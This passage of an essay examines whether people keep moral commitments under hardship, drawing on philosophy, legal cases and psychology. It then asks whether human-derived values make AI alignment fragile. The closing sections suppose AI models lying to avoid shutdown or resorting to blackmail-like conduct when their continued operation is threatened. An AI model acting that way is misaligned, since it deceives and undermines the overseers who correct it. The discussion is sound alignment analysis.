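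Hume's exemption covers different cases from Aquinas's. One hungry person in a prosperous town gives the town no reason to abandon property, so Hume's main argument would not clearly excuse Helen Johnson's theft of eggs in Alabama, though Aquinas's might. In a general famine, Hume's argument permits more than Aquinas's, because it suspends property for everybody, while Aquinas lets people take only what others can spare.

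This makes Hume vulnerable to an objection that Bierson and Sigourney raise against Thomas Hobbes. Hobbes held that no law can oblige people to give up their survival. Bierson and Sigourney reply that this would let a starving person take food from another starving person as freely as from a rich one. Hume has a partial answer, because he allows only those means of survival that prudence recommends and "humanity" permits. Humanity, or concern for others, still applies after justice has lapsed. Someone who snatches a child's last piece of bread may not have violated the child's property rights, but has still acted cruelly.

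Property rules may also stay useful for longer than Hume suggests. The woman in Abyei who lent two cows to a neighbour during the famine might have refused if ownership had meant nothing. Hume's argument therefore applies only when following the rules has stopped helping people survive, which is hard to judge during a famine.

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) adopts much of Hume's account and holds that questions of justice arise under moderate scarcity. Resources are scarce enough that people need to cooperate, but conditions are not so harsh that cooperation is bound to fail. People also have conflicting aims, so they need principles for dividing what they produce together.

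This explains when a society needs principles of justice, but not what a starving person may do. Rawls says more about that in discussing natural duties, which we owe to people in general. He holds that we have a duty to do a great deal of good for others when we can do so fairly easily, but not when it would require a large sacrifice. Someone who helps anyway does something admirable that nobody could have demanded.

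If Rawls is right, many people who stop sharing in a famine have not broken any commitment. A family has a duty to give away grain it can spare, but giving away its last sack would be more than duty requires. This limit applies to the duty to help, so it doesn't follow that people may injure others whenever refraining would be a hardship.

### The man on the plank

Philosophers have long discussed a shipwrecked man who saves himself by pushing another off a plank that can support only one of them. Francis Bacon thought this was justifiable. Immanuel Kant disagreed, because the man who is pushed off has attacked nobody, and no necessity can make violence against him lawful.

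Kant nevertheless thought that no criminal law could punish the killer, because no threat of punishment could deter him. He will certainly drown now if he leaves the other man on the plank, whereas the worst the law can threaten for pushing him off is execution later, which he may escape. Kant concluded that the act is wrong but exempt from punishment, and criticised lawyers who mistake this exemption for lawfulness.

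Kant's reasoning would also cover a starving thief, because the threat of prison cannot outweigh certain death. It covers few other people in hardship, since a family that is short of money but has food in the house can still be deterred. Punishment may also have purposes besides deterring the person in danger, such as making clear that the victim had a right to live. A society could want to punish for that reason even if the threat would never have stopped a shipwrecked person from pushing another off a plank.

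### Dudley and Stephens

In 1884 an English court decided a real case of this kind. *Regina v. Dudley and Stephens* gives the facts as the jury found them. On 5 July, a storm forced the four-man crew of an English yacht into an open boat 1,600 miles from the Cape of Good Hope. Thomas Dudley, Edwin Stephens, a man named Brooks and Richard Parker, who was 17, had two one-pound tins of turnips and no water. On the fourth day they caught a small turtle, which they finished on the twelfth. They ate nothing for the next eight days and drank only the rain they could catch in their capes.

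On the eighteenth day Dudley and Stephens suggested killing one person to save the rest. Brooks objected, and nobody asked Parker. Dudley later proposed drawing lots, but Brooks refused. Dudley and Stephens then talked about their families and said it would be better to kill the boy. On 25 July no ship was in sight, and Parker lay helpless in the bottom of the boat, ill from hunger and drinking seawater. Dudley prayed for forgiveness, told Parker his time had come, and cut his throat. The three men fed on his body for four days, until a passing ship rescued them.

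The jury found that the men would probably have died without eating Parker, and that he would probably have died before them. It also found that there was no more need to kill him than any of the others. It left the judges to decide whether killing him was murder.

In *The Queen v. Dudley and Stephens*, Lord Coleridge and four other judges of the England and Wales High Court unanimously rejected the defence's argument that necessity justified the killing. Earlier authorities conflicted. Bacon had written that it was no crime to steal food out of hunger or to push someone off a plank to avoid drowning. The seventeenth-century judge Matthew Hale had held that hungry thieves were still guilty, and that a person should die rather than kill someone innocent. The judges followed Hale. They reasoned that if hunger could not excuse theft, it could hardly excuse murder.

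One of Lord Coleridge's arguments fails. He said that a ship might have come the next day, making the killing unnecessary, or never, making it useless. But a ship came on the fourth day, and the jury found that without the killing all three men would probably have died by then, so it probably saved them.

His better arguments would still apply. He asked who was to judge when such a killing was necessary, and how anyone could measure the value of one life against another. The defence would leave that judgment to the person who stood to benefit, and here the two men had chosen the youngest and weakest. Another judge, Sir William Grove, added that if no ship had come, the same reasoning would have allowed the survivors to go on killing until one was left.

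Lord Coleridge also argued that people sometimes have a duty to die for others, as a captain does for his crew. He praised the men of the Birkenhead and said that men had not shrunk from such duties. The survival rates of ships' crews give little support to that claim, although they are little evidence of motives. But the judgment did not depend on people usually being so brave, and he admitted that "We are often compelled to set up standards we cannot reach ourselves". He thought compassion should affect the punishment but not the definition of murder.

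The court sentenced both men to death, and the Crown reduced this to six months in prison. The conviction meant that the men had no justification, and the short sentence reflected their powerful excuse. *The Mignonette Case*, in New Zealand's *Mataura Ensign*, called the trial a "solemn but perhaps necessary farce", but the outcome was more coherent than that suggests. A century later, in *R v Howe*, English judges still treated *R v Dudley and Stephens* as good law.

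The evidence suggests that Dudley and Stephens broke a commitment they still held. A man who saw nothing wrong in killing would not have prayed for forgiveness beforehand. They also cited their families as a reason before the killing, which is when Sykes and Matza would expect an excuse to help someone break a rule he still accepts.

A fair draw would have been easier to defend. If all four would otherwise have died, drawing lots would have given each a three-in-four chance of surviving the draw, and they might all have agreed to it in advance. But that defence would rest on their agreement rather than their need, and Brooks did not agree, while Parker had no chance to.

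### How far need exempts

The case for exempting a starving person from a rule is stronger when they take a loaf from a full shop than when they kill someone. The shopkeeper loses little, can recover the loss, and did not need the loaf to survive, whereas Parker needed his life as much as the others needed theirs. The principle that Bierson and Sigourney draw from Aquinas therefore permits the theft and forbids the killing without a separate rule about murder.

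Lying is harder to classify as excused or justified. The Kenyan players who lied about coins took money from a research budget that could presumably spare it, and some of them were short of food. But they also deceived someone, and Aquinas, who thought the hungry could take bread, held that every lie was wrong. A less strict moralist might permit a lie that fed a child, but few would extend this to a player who had enough to eat.

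Lord Coleridge's worry about people judging their own case also applies to theft. When asked in general, Sharma's participants said that deprivation was no excuse, but they were more willing to accept it as an excuse when they felt deprived themselves. This could mean that hardship biases people in their own favour, or that comfortable people underestimate hardship. Comfortable people also have an interest in the verdict, since they are more likely to own what a hungry person would take.

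Rawls offers a way to reduce both biases. He asks which principles people would choose for a society if they did not know their own place in it. Someone who did not know whether they would be the baker or the starving customer would have good reason to permit the theft, because starving to death is a much greater harm than losing a loaf. They would also want safeguards against false claims of need. Aquinas's requirement that the need be evident is one safeguard, and a government that opens its granaries, as Hume describes, spares people from judging for themselves.

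### How much recorded failure might be exemption

Some people who appear to break a moral commitment are exempt from it, and their share probably varies widely between kinds of evidence. It may be largest in famines, where many people who stopped sharing had nothing to spare and so, on Rawls's view, had no duty to share. Some of the people who took fuel in Bavaria in the 1840s may have had as good a claim as a person who takes bread. Students who cheat in a laboratory after missing lunch have no such claim.

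The Kenyan results give a rough upper limit on the share of cheats who were exempt. During the crisis about 72% of players cheated, and half had worried about food in the previous week. If every worried player cheated and was exempt, that leaves 22% of all players who cheated without that worry, so at most about seven in ten cheats were exempt. The true share is probably much smaller, because worrying about food is not the same as having none, and 43% of players had cheated before the crisis began.

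Researchers could learn more by recording what people take, from whom, and when they stop. We would expect a person relying on a genuine exemption to take food or something that will buy it, choose an owner with plenty, and stop once the need is met. In the experiments with thirsty people, participants cheated only for a prize that would relieve their thirst. That fits part of this pattern, but it also fits an excuse that covers only drink.

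Whether people think they deserve their hardship could help to separate excuses from justifications. A man who gambled away his wages is as hungry as one whose employer cheated him, so an exemption based on need alone should cover both. Sharma and colleagues found that deprivation had less effect on cheating when it seemed deserved, which suggests that their participants were acting more on a grievance than on need. Researchers could test whether the same is true in serious hardship by asking people before, during and after a crisis which acts they would permit, including acts against themselves. A person who defends taking a neighbour's grain, but would call it theft if the neighbour took theirs in the same circumstances, is making an excuse.

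## Why some people hold to their commitments when others do not

Some people keep their commitments even in the worst conditions. A chief in Abyei went on giving away milk during the famine, Brooks refused to take part in killing Richard Parker, and roughly 28% of the Kenyan players stayed honest during the crisis. Better character is the obvious explanation, but since the late 1990s some philosophers have argued that character explains much less of what people do than we tend to think.

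### The situationist argument

Gilbert Harman and John Doris used situationism, a movement in psychology that stressed how much conduct depends on circumstances, to challenge Aristotle's idea of a virtue as a settled disposition to act well even when it is difficult. Doris (1998), in *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics*, calls such traits robust. If most people had them, experiments should find the same people acting well across very different situations, and Doris argues that experiments do not find this.

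In one experiment, a woman dropped a folder of papers in front of people leaving a phone booth. Of 16 people who had just found a dime planted in the phone by the researchers, 14 helped her. Of 25 who had found nothing, one did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) describes another experiment, in which people heard a crash and a woman's scream from the next room. When they were alone, 70% helped, but only 7% did when they were with a stranger who ignored the noise. In the best-known of these studies, by Stanley Milgram, 65% of participants obeyed an experimenter's orders to give someone what they thought were lethal electric shocks.

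Harman and Doris argued that a dime is no reason to help anyone, so people whose help depends on finding one are not responding reliably to the other person's need. Their criticism was not simply that people behave badly, since most of those who found a dime behaved well. Doris concludes that most people have only "local" traits, such as honesty in one narrow kind of situation, although a few may be truly virtuous. Harman once suggested that there may be no such thing as character, but later denied that social psychology shows this.

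In the larger experiments, missing a meal or being slightly short of money made little difference to whether people kept their commitments. That is a smaller effect than one might expect if a dime can decide whether people help. The Kenyans who cheated during the crisis had a serious reason to want more money.

### The hurried seminarians

In *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, Darley and Batson (1973) studied students at Princeton Theological Seminary, who had good reason to think they should help a stranger. They asked each student to prepare a short talk and walk to another building to record it. Some were to speak about careers for seminary graduates, and others about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller helps a wounded man after two religious officials have walked past him. The researchers told some students they were late, some that the assistant was ready for them, and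 some that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning.

Of the students with time to spare, 63% offered some kind of help, compared with 45% of those in a moderate hurry and 10% of those who were late. Some students on their way to talk about the parable stepped over the man.

Only 40 students took part, so these percentages are 5 of 8, 10 of 22 and 1 of 10. If one of the five unhurried helpers had walked on, the difference between the least and most hurried groups would not have been statistically significant on a standard exact test. Hurry probably does reduce helping, but the study is too small to show by how much.

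Darley and Batson's Good Samaritan study is often cited as evidence that thinking about one's values makes no difference to whether one helps, but it is weak evidence for this. Among students preparing to discuss the parable, 53% helped a stranger, compared with 29% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, so Darley and Batson concluded that the parable had not increased helping. *Good Samaritans in experiments*, a critique on LessWrong, argues that so small a study could detect only a very large effect. The results are compatible with effects ranging from a slight fall in helping to a rise of more than 50 percentage points.

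The students who walked past did so for different reasons. Almost all of them later recalled the man as possibly needing help, but some said they had not thought so when they passed him. This resembles the tunnelling that scarcity theory describes. Others arrived looking anxious, apparently because they had decided not to stop. Darley and Batson point out that the experimenter was relying on these students to be on time, so "conflict, rather than callousness" could explain their choice. In a small 1978 experiment that supported this explanation, Batson and other colleagues found that hurry reduced helping mainly when students believed the researcher badly needed their data.

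#### How the findings have fared

Alfano argues in *A plague on both your houses* that the results most damaging to the idea of character have replicated poorly or not at all. In these studies, something trivial, such as a smell or the wording of a question, seemed to change what people did. The dime experiment also had replication problems, though many other studies have found that a good mood makes people more helpful.

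People may also help more often outside a laboratory than the findings on bystanders suggest. *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* cites an analysis of 219 security-camera recordings of public aggression in three countries, in which at least one bystander intervened in 91% of incidents. But most individual bystanders did nothing, since on average fewer than four of the about 16 people present stepped in.

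Doris's side replies that its case never depended on a few experiments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* argues that a wide range of research, history and biography shows how sensitive conduct is to circumstances. Alfano agrees that circumstances matter a great deal, citing research in which eight features of situations explained 24% to 74% of the variation in people's behaviour, while broad personality traits explained 3% to 18%. But these features include having a job to do, being blamed and having a chance to deceive someone, which can all give people reasons to act differently. Alfano therefore thinks the research supports the traditional picture of people as responsive to reasons, including bad ones.

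### Virtue as judgement, skill or mixture

The philosopher Rachana Kamtekar argues that Harman and Doris attack a cruder idea of character than Aristotle's. Kamtekar defines a virtue as a disposition to judge, feel and act appropriately, so a virtuous person will do different things in different circumstances. People may also look inconsistent while acting consistently on their own values and plans. For example, Helen Johnson, who stole eggs in Alabama, might never have stolen for herself but might always have put hungry children first.

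Kamtekar's reply would also allow that a seminarian who hurried on was keeping a promise to the experimenter. In *No Character or Personality*, Harman (2003) rejects a similar suggestion by Robert Solomon that the study was really about punctuality. Kamtekar's reply cannot explain why some students did not notice the man's distress. Nor could anyone justify refusing to help by saying that they had not found a dime. A philosopher could also invent priorities to make almost any conduct look consistent. Alfano accuses many defenders of virtue, including Kamtekar, of protecting their theories from evidence in this way.

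Julia Annas compares virtue to a practical skill. *Comments on Intelligent Virtue* (Adams, 2015) explains that, for Annas, a virtue develops through habit but remains guided by thought, so it is more than a routine. This suggests why a person who is honest in comfortable times might fail in a crisis, much as someone who has driven only in good weather might lose control on ice.

However, skills tend to be narrow. *Moral Psychology* gives the example of baseball enthusiasts, whose excellent memory for baseball doesn't extend to other subjects. Chess players can also judge their progress by whether they win, while people disagree about what counts as living well. If virtue takes as much practice as chess, few people will have it. Many virtue theorists accept this, as Aristotle did, and can point to the third or so of Milgram's participants who refused to give the strongest shocks. But they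 need another account of how everyone else behaves.

Christian Miller offers one explanation. He thinks most people have traits that affect their conduct in many kinds of situation, but that are neither good enough to be virtues nor bad enough to be vices. A 2014 review of his book *Moral Character* gives the example of a person who feels guilty about breaking a camera and is then more likely to help a stranger who has dropped some sweets. The person has a real disposition to help, but it depends partly on a wish to relieve guilt.

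Miller's view fits the evidence on hardship better than the idea that a crisis either destroys good character or exposes bad character. A person might be disposed to tell the truth when a lie would bring in little, to lie when they badly need the money, and to feel ashamed afterwards. Losing their income would change which of these dispositions showed without changing the trait. The economic model of cheating implies the same when it treats honesty as something people weigh against what they would gain by lying.

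### Stable differences in honesty

People differ in how honest they are, and a questionnaire can partly predict who will cheat. It measures Honesty-Humility, one of six broad dimensions in a widely used model of personality. For example, people score lower if they agree that they would be tempted to use counterfeit money when sure of getting away with it. Thielmann, Hilbig and colleagues (2023), in *Cheating to benefit others*, cite studies in which high scorers cheated less across different tasks, rewards and levels of anonymity.

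Thielmann and colleagues tested whether these people would still be honest when a lie helped someone else. In their first study, 775 people in Germany tossed a coin twice in private and reported whether both tosses had matched the side they chose. A "yes" earned €5 for the player, another participant or a children's charity. If everyone had been honest, about 25% would have said yes, but 49% did, which implies that about 32% of those who lost had lied. High scorers tended to lie less whoever received the money, and a second study of 737 people in Britain supported this. They seem to have been committed to honesty itself, as well as to treating others fairly.

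In an earlier study that Thielmann and colleagues describe, the correlation between the trait and selfish lying was −0.35, so the trait accounted for about 12% of the variation. That can correspond to a substantial difference in behavior. Suppose 200 people play, half of them lie, and the same correlation holds between lying and being in the higher-scoring half. About 33 of the 100 high scorers would lie, compared with 67 of the 100 low scorers.

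Traits also predict a long series of choices much better than a single one. Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May found in the 1920s that a child's honesty in one situation was a poor guide to their honesty in the next. Suppose the correlation between any two situations is only 0.2. If we instead average each child's conduct over ten situations and compare it with their average over ten others, the expected correlation is

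(10 × 0.2) / (1 + 9 × 0.2) = 0.71

because chance influences largely cancel out. Doris can therefore be right that character tells us little about whether someone will stop for a stranger today, even if it tells us a good deal about how they will behave over a year. By this reasoning, character should show more clearly in a long famine than in a shipwreck, provided that people still have real choices to make.

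That is only an inference, because these studies involved small sums and people who were mostly not in need. We also do not know whether the Kenyans who stayed honest had stronger scruples, more savings or less contact with people who cheated. Researchers could find out by measuring Honesty-Humility before a crisis and comparing how much high and low scorers cheat during it.

### People who hid Jews

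Some people in Nazi-occupied Europe hid Jews for months or years, often risking their lives. *The Altruistic Personality* (1988), by the sociologists Samuel and Pearl Oliner, compared 406 of these rescuers with 126 people who lived in the same countries but rescued no one. The rescuers more often described close families, parents who reasoned with them instead of hitting them, and a belief that their obligations extended to all kinds of people.

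Only 11% of them said they had first helped mainly because of a principle such as justice. Another 52% said they had helped because a group or authority they respected, such as their church, expected it of them, and 37% were moved mainly by a victim's suffering.

The political scientist Kristen Monroe puts more weight on identity. In long interviews, rescuers told her that they had not really made a choice, because turning people away was unthinkable for someone like them. They saw themselves as connected to all other people. Bystanders also said they had no choice, but they tended to describe themselves as isolated and powerless.

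#### Explaining rescue after the event

These interviews took place decades after the war, after many rescuers had received public honours. A person who hid a family for two years may come to believe they were always the kind of person who would, and a bystander has an obvious reason to remember being powerless. The identities Monroe found could therefore partly result from what people did.

Opportunity mattered too. About two-thirds of the Oliners' rescuers first helped because someone asked them. When Federico Varese and Meir Yaish reanalysed the data in 2000, they found that 96% of those who were asked had agreed. That rate can't be generalised to the whole population, because the Oliners deliberately interviewed about three rescuers for every non-rescuer. Still, some bystanders may have differed from rescuers mainly in that nobody asked them to help.

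Even a large difference between rescuers and bystanders would not let us predict who will become a rescuer. Suppose that one adult in 1,000 hid someone, and that 60% of rescuers but only 20% of other people believed they had obligations to everyone. Among a million adults, 600 rescuers and 199,800 others would hold this belief, so only about three in every 1,000 believers would be rescuers.

Researchers also disagree about what rescuers were like. The Oliners emphasised rescuers' ties to other people, but Nechama Tec, who studied rescuers in Poland, found that many were independent and did not fit in well with their communities, and that rescue often began without a plan. The two accounts may describe different circumstances. Someone in a sympathetic congregation could rely on others for help, while a Polish farmer had to be willing to defy neighbours who might inform the Germans.

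### Testimony from the camps

Prisoners in the Nazi and Soviet camps faced hunger, exhaustion and violence all at once, and survivors disagree about whether morality lasted there. Primo Levi, an Italian chemist who survived Auschwitz, wrote about a "grey zone" of prisoners who gained food or safety by helping to run the camp. They ranged from sweepers who worked for extra soup to Kapos, who supervised other prisoners and often beat them. Levi held that victims and perpetrators were morally different, but he thought few outsiders were in a position to judge people the camp had forced into such choices.

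Primo Levi wrote that in the summer of 1944, when the prisoners at Auschwitz were desperately thirsty, he found a little water in a pipe. He shared it secretly with his closest friend, Alberto, but not with another companion, Daniele, who saw them. After the liberation, Daniele asked why Levi had left him out, and Levi was still ashamed of it forty years later. His concern for others had narrowed to one person, but his shame suggests that he remained committed to sharing with the others too.

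Varlam Shalamov, who spent many years in Soviet camps, wrote that hunger and cold destroyed friendship, compassion and honesty, leaving little but anger. Viktor Frankl, a psychiatrist who survived Auschwitz and other Nazi camps, remembered a few men who comforted others and gave away their last piece of bread. He took this as proof that people can always choose their attitude. Gustaw Herling, a Polish prisoner in a Soviet camp, drew almost the opposite lesson, that people can be human only in human conditions and that it is senseless to judge them by what they do in inhuman ones.

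In *Facing the Extreme* (1991), the critic Tzvetan Todorov, who was not a survivor, used memoirs like these to argue that moral life continued in the camps. He looked less for heroism than for what he called ordinary virtues: keeping one's dignity, caring for particular people, and pursuing truth or beauty, as Levi did when he tried to recite Dante to a fellow prisoner. Todorov accepted that beyond a certain point of suffering, we can no longer learn anything about a person from their actions.

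Much of the disagreement is about how common such acts were and how severe the hunger had become. Frankl's few generous men are compatible with Shalamov's claim that most people lost their concern for others. We cannot work out the proportions from the memoirs, because only survivors wrote them. Levi believed that the best prisoners had mostly died, which would make decency look rarer in the memoirs than it was. But he also believed that survivors had often obtained some privilege, and those with more food may have found it easier to be decent. Those who survived by harming others also had reason to keep silent, so we do not know in which direction the testimony is biased.

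### What helps a commitment last

Rescuers and survivors often say the same things helped them keep their commitments: companions who shared the commitment, a decision made in advance, practice, and seeing the commitment as part of who they were. Experiments provide better evidence for companions and advance decisions than for practice and identity.

Companions can change what a person does within minutes. In one version of Milgram's experiment, two actors posing as fellow participants refused to continue. Only 4 of 40 people (10%) then went on to the strongest shock, compared with 65% in the standard version. Experiments on rule-breaking also show that people obey rules more when they see others obey them. Levi and Jean Améry, both unbelievers, reported that religious and politically committed prisoners generally held up better in the camps than they did. These are only recollections, but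 neither man had a stake in the claim. The prisoners they described had both a firm belief and companions who shared it, so their example cannot show which mattered more.

Randomised experiments also support deciding in advance. Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran pooled 94 tests of "if this happens, I will do that" plans and found that the plans had a medium-to-large effect on whether people reached their goals. Most of those goals, such as exercising, had little to do with morality. The experiments on honesty oaths tested a moral commitment, and people who had committed to being honest lied less, but none of the participants were hungry or afraid.

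A decision made in advance may work by stopping people from reconsidering when temptation could change their judgement. In June 1940, the day after France signed its armistice with Germany, the pastors of the French village of Le Chambon-sur-Lignon called on their congregation to resist any order that went against the Gospel. The village later sheltered many Jews. The Nazis offered to release imprisoned Jehovah's Witnesses who signed a statement renouncing their faith, and few signed. Their refusals are better evidence than a memory of good intentions, although the Witnesses in the camps had already stood firm under earlier threats. Tec's rescuers often began without a plan, so an advance decision is not always necessary.

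The evidence that practice helps people keep their commitments is weaker. In 1981 Ted Huston and colleagues compared 32 people who had intervened in violent crimes with similar people who had not, and found that more of the interveners had training in first aid, lifesaving or police work. Training may have made them readier to act, or people already inclined to help may have sought it out. Levi remembered a fellow prisoner, Steinlauf, who washed every day without soap and urged Levi to do the same, to refuse to become what the camp was trying to make of them. The Minnesota volunteers had months of practice at keeping to their diet, but they were also closely supervised and had companions who had made the same promise.

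Of the things that help people keep their commitments, identity is the one rescuers describe most vividly and the hardest to test, because researchers cannot assign people a lifelong sense of who they are and then observe how they act. The evidence linking the personality trait Honesty-Humility to cheating includes people's behavior as well as their self-reports, but it is still correlational.

All of these supports can strengthen bad commitments too. Members of the SS swore an oath, trained together and took pride in their loyalty. A firm resolution can also make people follow a good rule too rigidly. Someone who has decided never to steal may let a child starve rather than take bread from a rich man.

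## Whether human conduct is a sound template for machine values

People who keep their commitments in hard times often do so partly because they have companions, savings or supervision. An AI system that learned from their conduct might have none of these supports. Some researchers therefore worry that machines with human-derived values might behave well only while conditions are easy. Human-derived values are aims and rules that a system acquires from human text, choices, judgements or written principles.

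### The fragility argument

The worry amounts to this argument:

1. Machines take their values from human conduct, text or judgement.
2. Human conduct gives way under severe pressure.
3. A machine that learns from people also learns when they give way.
4. Machines will meet situations that play the role hardship plays for people.
5. A machine's good conduct may therefore give way in those situations.

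Nobody seems to have published the whole argument in this form. Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) come closest in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, because they accept something like each premise for language models, which learn by predicting human writing. They say that stress, fear and time pressure routinely make people lose self-control. They also think that models, by absorbing the record of how people deal with one another, learn the "full conditional repertoire of human interaction", including conduct that appears only in scarcity or conflict. In their view, high stakes or a threat to a model's continued operation can bring out this conduct.

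Sornette and colleagues call the idea of a universally moral AI "ill-defined" because morality depends so much on circumstances. They do not conclude that people are a poor template, and they think the main danger is AI amplifying conflicts people already have. They also deny that language models reason morally, so they would not describe a model as breaking a commitment.

Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike those they trained on. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, the AI safety writer Wei Dai sees no reason to expect human values to hold up better in unfamiliar situations. *Human safety problem*, a wiki page of quotations, includes the suggestion that human friendliness is largely a means of cooperating with people of similar power. If so, suddenly gaining power could test a person's values as severely as suddenly going hungry.

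People abandon moral commitments under acute hardship only some of the time. Cheating rose sharply in Kenya, but people in fires and earthquakes mostly help each other. But even rare lapses would be a problem in machines that copied human conduct. If a system handled a million tasks a day and lapsed on one in 10,000, it would lapse 100 times a day.

### Fragility of value

The argument is easy to confuse with the fragility of value, a claim Eliezer Yudkowsky made in a 2009 essay. He argued that the future would contain almost nothing worthwhile unless it was shaped by something that had inherited human values in detail. For example, a powerful system that had learned every human value except our dislike of boredom might fill the future with one pleasant experience, repeated endlessly.

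Yudkowsky's claim is about values with the wrong content, while the fragility argument is about values that do not hold steady. The system in the example might keep its wrong values under any pressure. But a weak system could learn exactly what honesty requires and still lie to avoid a shutdown, without much effect on the future. Evidence about hungry people is relevant only to the second system.

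Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, call it a familiar point in AI safety that slightly wrong goals in a sufficiently powerful system could easily lead to catastrophe. If a machine learned from people to make exceptions to its values in hard times, and nobody noticed, that might be an error of this kind.

### How values reach machines

Developers can take values from people in several ways, and usually combine them. Some methods pass on what people do, and others pass on what people say or approve of.

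#### Imitating text

A language model learns to predict the next word in a large body of human writing. Suppose that 5% of the comfortable characters in its training stories steal, and 60% of the starving ones do. A model that applied the average rate to every character would predict badly for both groups, so training pushes it to learn the difference. A model can therefore learn the conditions under which people break rules without anyone intending to teach it.

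Sornette and colleagues use a theory by the anthropologist Alan Fiske to describe what models learn. Fiske distinguished four ways of relating to others: sharing as one group, deferring to authority, keeping things even, and trading at a price. Most writing shows people cooperating, so models normally cooperate. But the writing they learn from also includes unequal treaties, debt traps and ultimatums. Sornette and colleagues see blackmail as an extreme combination of authority and trade, in which one person uses power over another to charge a price for silence.

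A model can learn to predict theft without becoming inclined to steal. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that models first learn to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. On this account, the model can still simulate a starving thief, but what matters is how the assistant behaves under pressure. If the assistant resembles a decent person, it may also abandon its commitments under enough pressure, as a decent person might.

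#### Inferring preferences from choices

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what people want from what they do. It assumes that people act to obtain some reward, then searches for the reward function (a rule that scores actions and outcomes) that best explains their choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that economists independently developed very similar methods. In the largest published application Rawat and Rust know of, researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn which routes travellers prefer, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

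Value learning means inferring what people value from what they do or say so that a machine can act on it. A reward function can guide a machine in situations where nobody has shown it what to do, so an error in the function may stay hidden until such a situation arises.

Many of these methods assume that people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes, especially when the options are close. For someone deciding whether to cheat, this gives

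P(cheat) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(gain − C)))

Here the gain is how much the money would raise the person's utility, and C is how much lying itself would lower it. β (beta) measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When β is 0 they choose at random, and when it is very large they almost always pick the better one.

When the Kenyan players could gain 40 shillings by lying, 29% cheated before the crisis and 55% during it. Assuming logarithmic utility, the 40 shillings would have raised a player's utility by 0.27 before the crisis and 0.49 during it. Each row of this table fits both cheating rates.

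| β | C before | C during | What a machine would conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.16 | 0.28 | People lost most of their attachment to honesty |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.45 | Their attachment to honesty did not change |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.47 | They became more attached to honesty |

The rows lead to different predictions for what would happen if incomes recovered. With a constant cost of 0.45, cheating would return to 29%. If the cost had fallen to 0.28 and stayed there, about 50% would go on cheating.

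The Kenyan game also had stakes of 120 and 200 shillings, which gives six cheating rates in all. The extra data help, but they don't settle whether people's attachment to honesty weakened. If utility is logarithmic and β is about 1.7 throughout, C has to fall from 0.78 to 0.38, so that attachment seems to have halved. But if utility is −1/√Y, where Y is income, the curve bends slightly more sharply than the logarithm, and a constant C fits almost as well.

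| Gain from lying | Actual cheating rate | Falling cost, logarithmic utility | Constant cost, utility −1/√Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 shillings, before | 29% | 30% | 30% |
| 120 shillings, before | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| 200 shillings, before | 56% | 56% | 55% |
| 40 shillings, during | 55% | 54% | 48% |
| 120 shillings, during | 75% | 76% | 76% |
| 200 shillings, during | 86% | 85% | 85% |

To choose between these explanations, a machine would need an estimate of how much a shilling is worth to a family short of food. It could try to infer this from other choices, such as how far people walk for a day's wages, but it would have to assume something about how well people make those choices.

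Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that no behaviour by itself reveals what a person wants. They divide a person into a reward function, which describes the person's wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, given a suitable planner. A thief, for example, may want to steal, or may want not to steal but be bad at acting on that want.

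In the Kenyan case, a machine could suppose that players disliked money, enjoyed lying, and tended to choose whatever they liked less. This reverses the sign of both β and (gain − C), so the formula gives the same cheating rates.

This explanation is absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simple theories does not rule it out. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a theory, and find that reversing both signs adds almost nothing to that length. Some of the simplest theories are useless, such as the theory that a person wants nothing and just does what they do. They argue, but do not prove, that a realistic theory is probably longer, because it has to include how strongly each bias affects each choice. They conclude that a machine also needs "normative assumptions", which it cannot get from observation alone.

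Whether a machine infers that a hungry thief has broken a commitment or revised it depends on what it assumes about how people's actions relate to their values. If it assumes that people always do what they think they ought to do, it would infer, as Hare would, that the theft shows the thief's real principles. If it assumes that hunger interferes with judgement, it would infer that the thief still values honesty. Observing more thefts would not show which assumption is right.

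The result does not make value learning hopeless. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about each other's motives, so people must share assumptions that developers could build into machines. A machine might, for instance, treat remorse as evidence that an act went against the person's values. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, think no model of human choice will ever be completely accurate, so they study how much error a method can tolerate. They cite experiments in which wrong models of choice led to large errors about what people want, and better models reduced those errors. A model that treats lapses as random mistakes could badly misjudge the values of people who cheat whenever money is short, because their lapses follow a pattern. Better research on hardship would therefore help developers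 improve these models.

Even a machine that understood someone perfectly might not know which of their preferences to serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) describes two cases with the same mathematical structure, yet our intuitions favour the "energized" version of Diana in one and the "natural" version of Bob in the other. Similarly, a person might want a machine to help them steal when hungry and want it to refuse once they have eaten, and we can't tell from the mathematics which wish should count.

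#### Learning from approval

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a system's actions and training reinforces the ones they prefer. People can often judge an action more easily than they can perform it. Dale and Saad give the example of a simulated agent that learned to do a backflip because people repeatedly chose which of two attempts looked more like a backflip.

Training on human ratings passes on people's standards, which may be stricter than their conduct. Raters are usually not hungry or in danger, and Sharma and colleagues found that people who feel deprived are more lenient towards cheats who are also deprived. But raters mostly judge ordinary cases, so the system has to extrapolate to extreme ones. Sornette and colleagues think feedback makes cooperative conduct more prominent without removing the alternatives.

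#### Written principles

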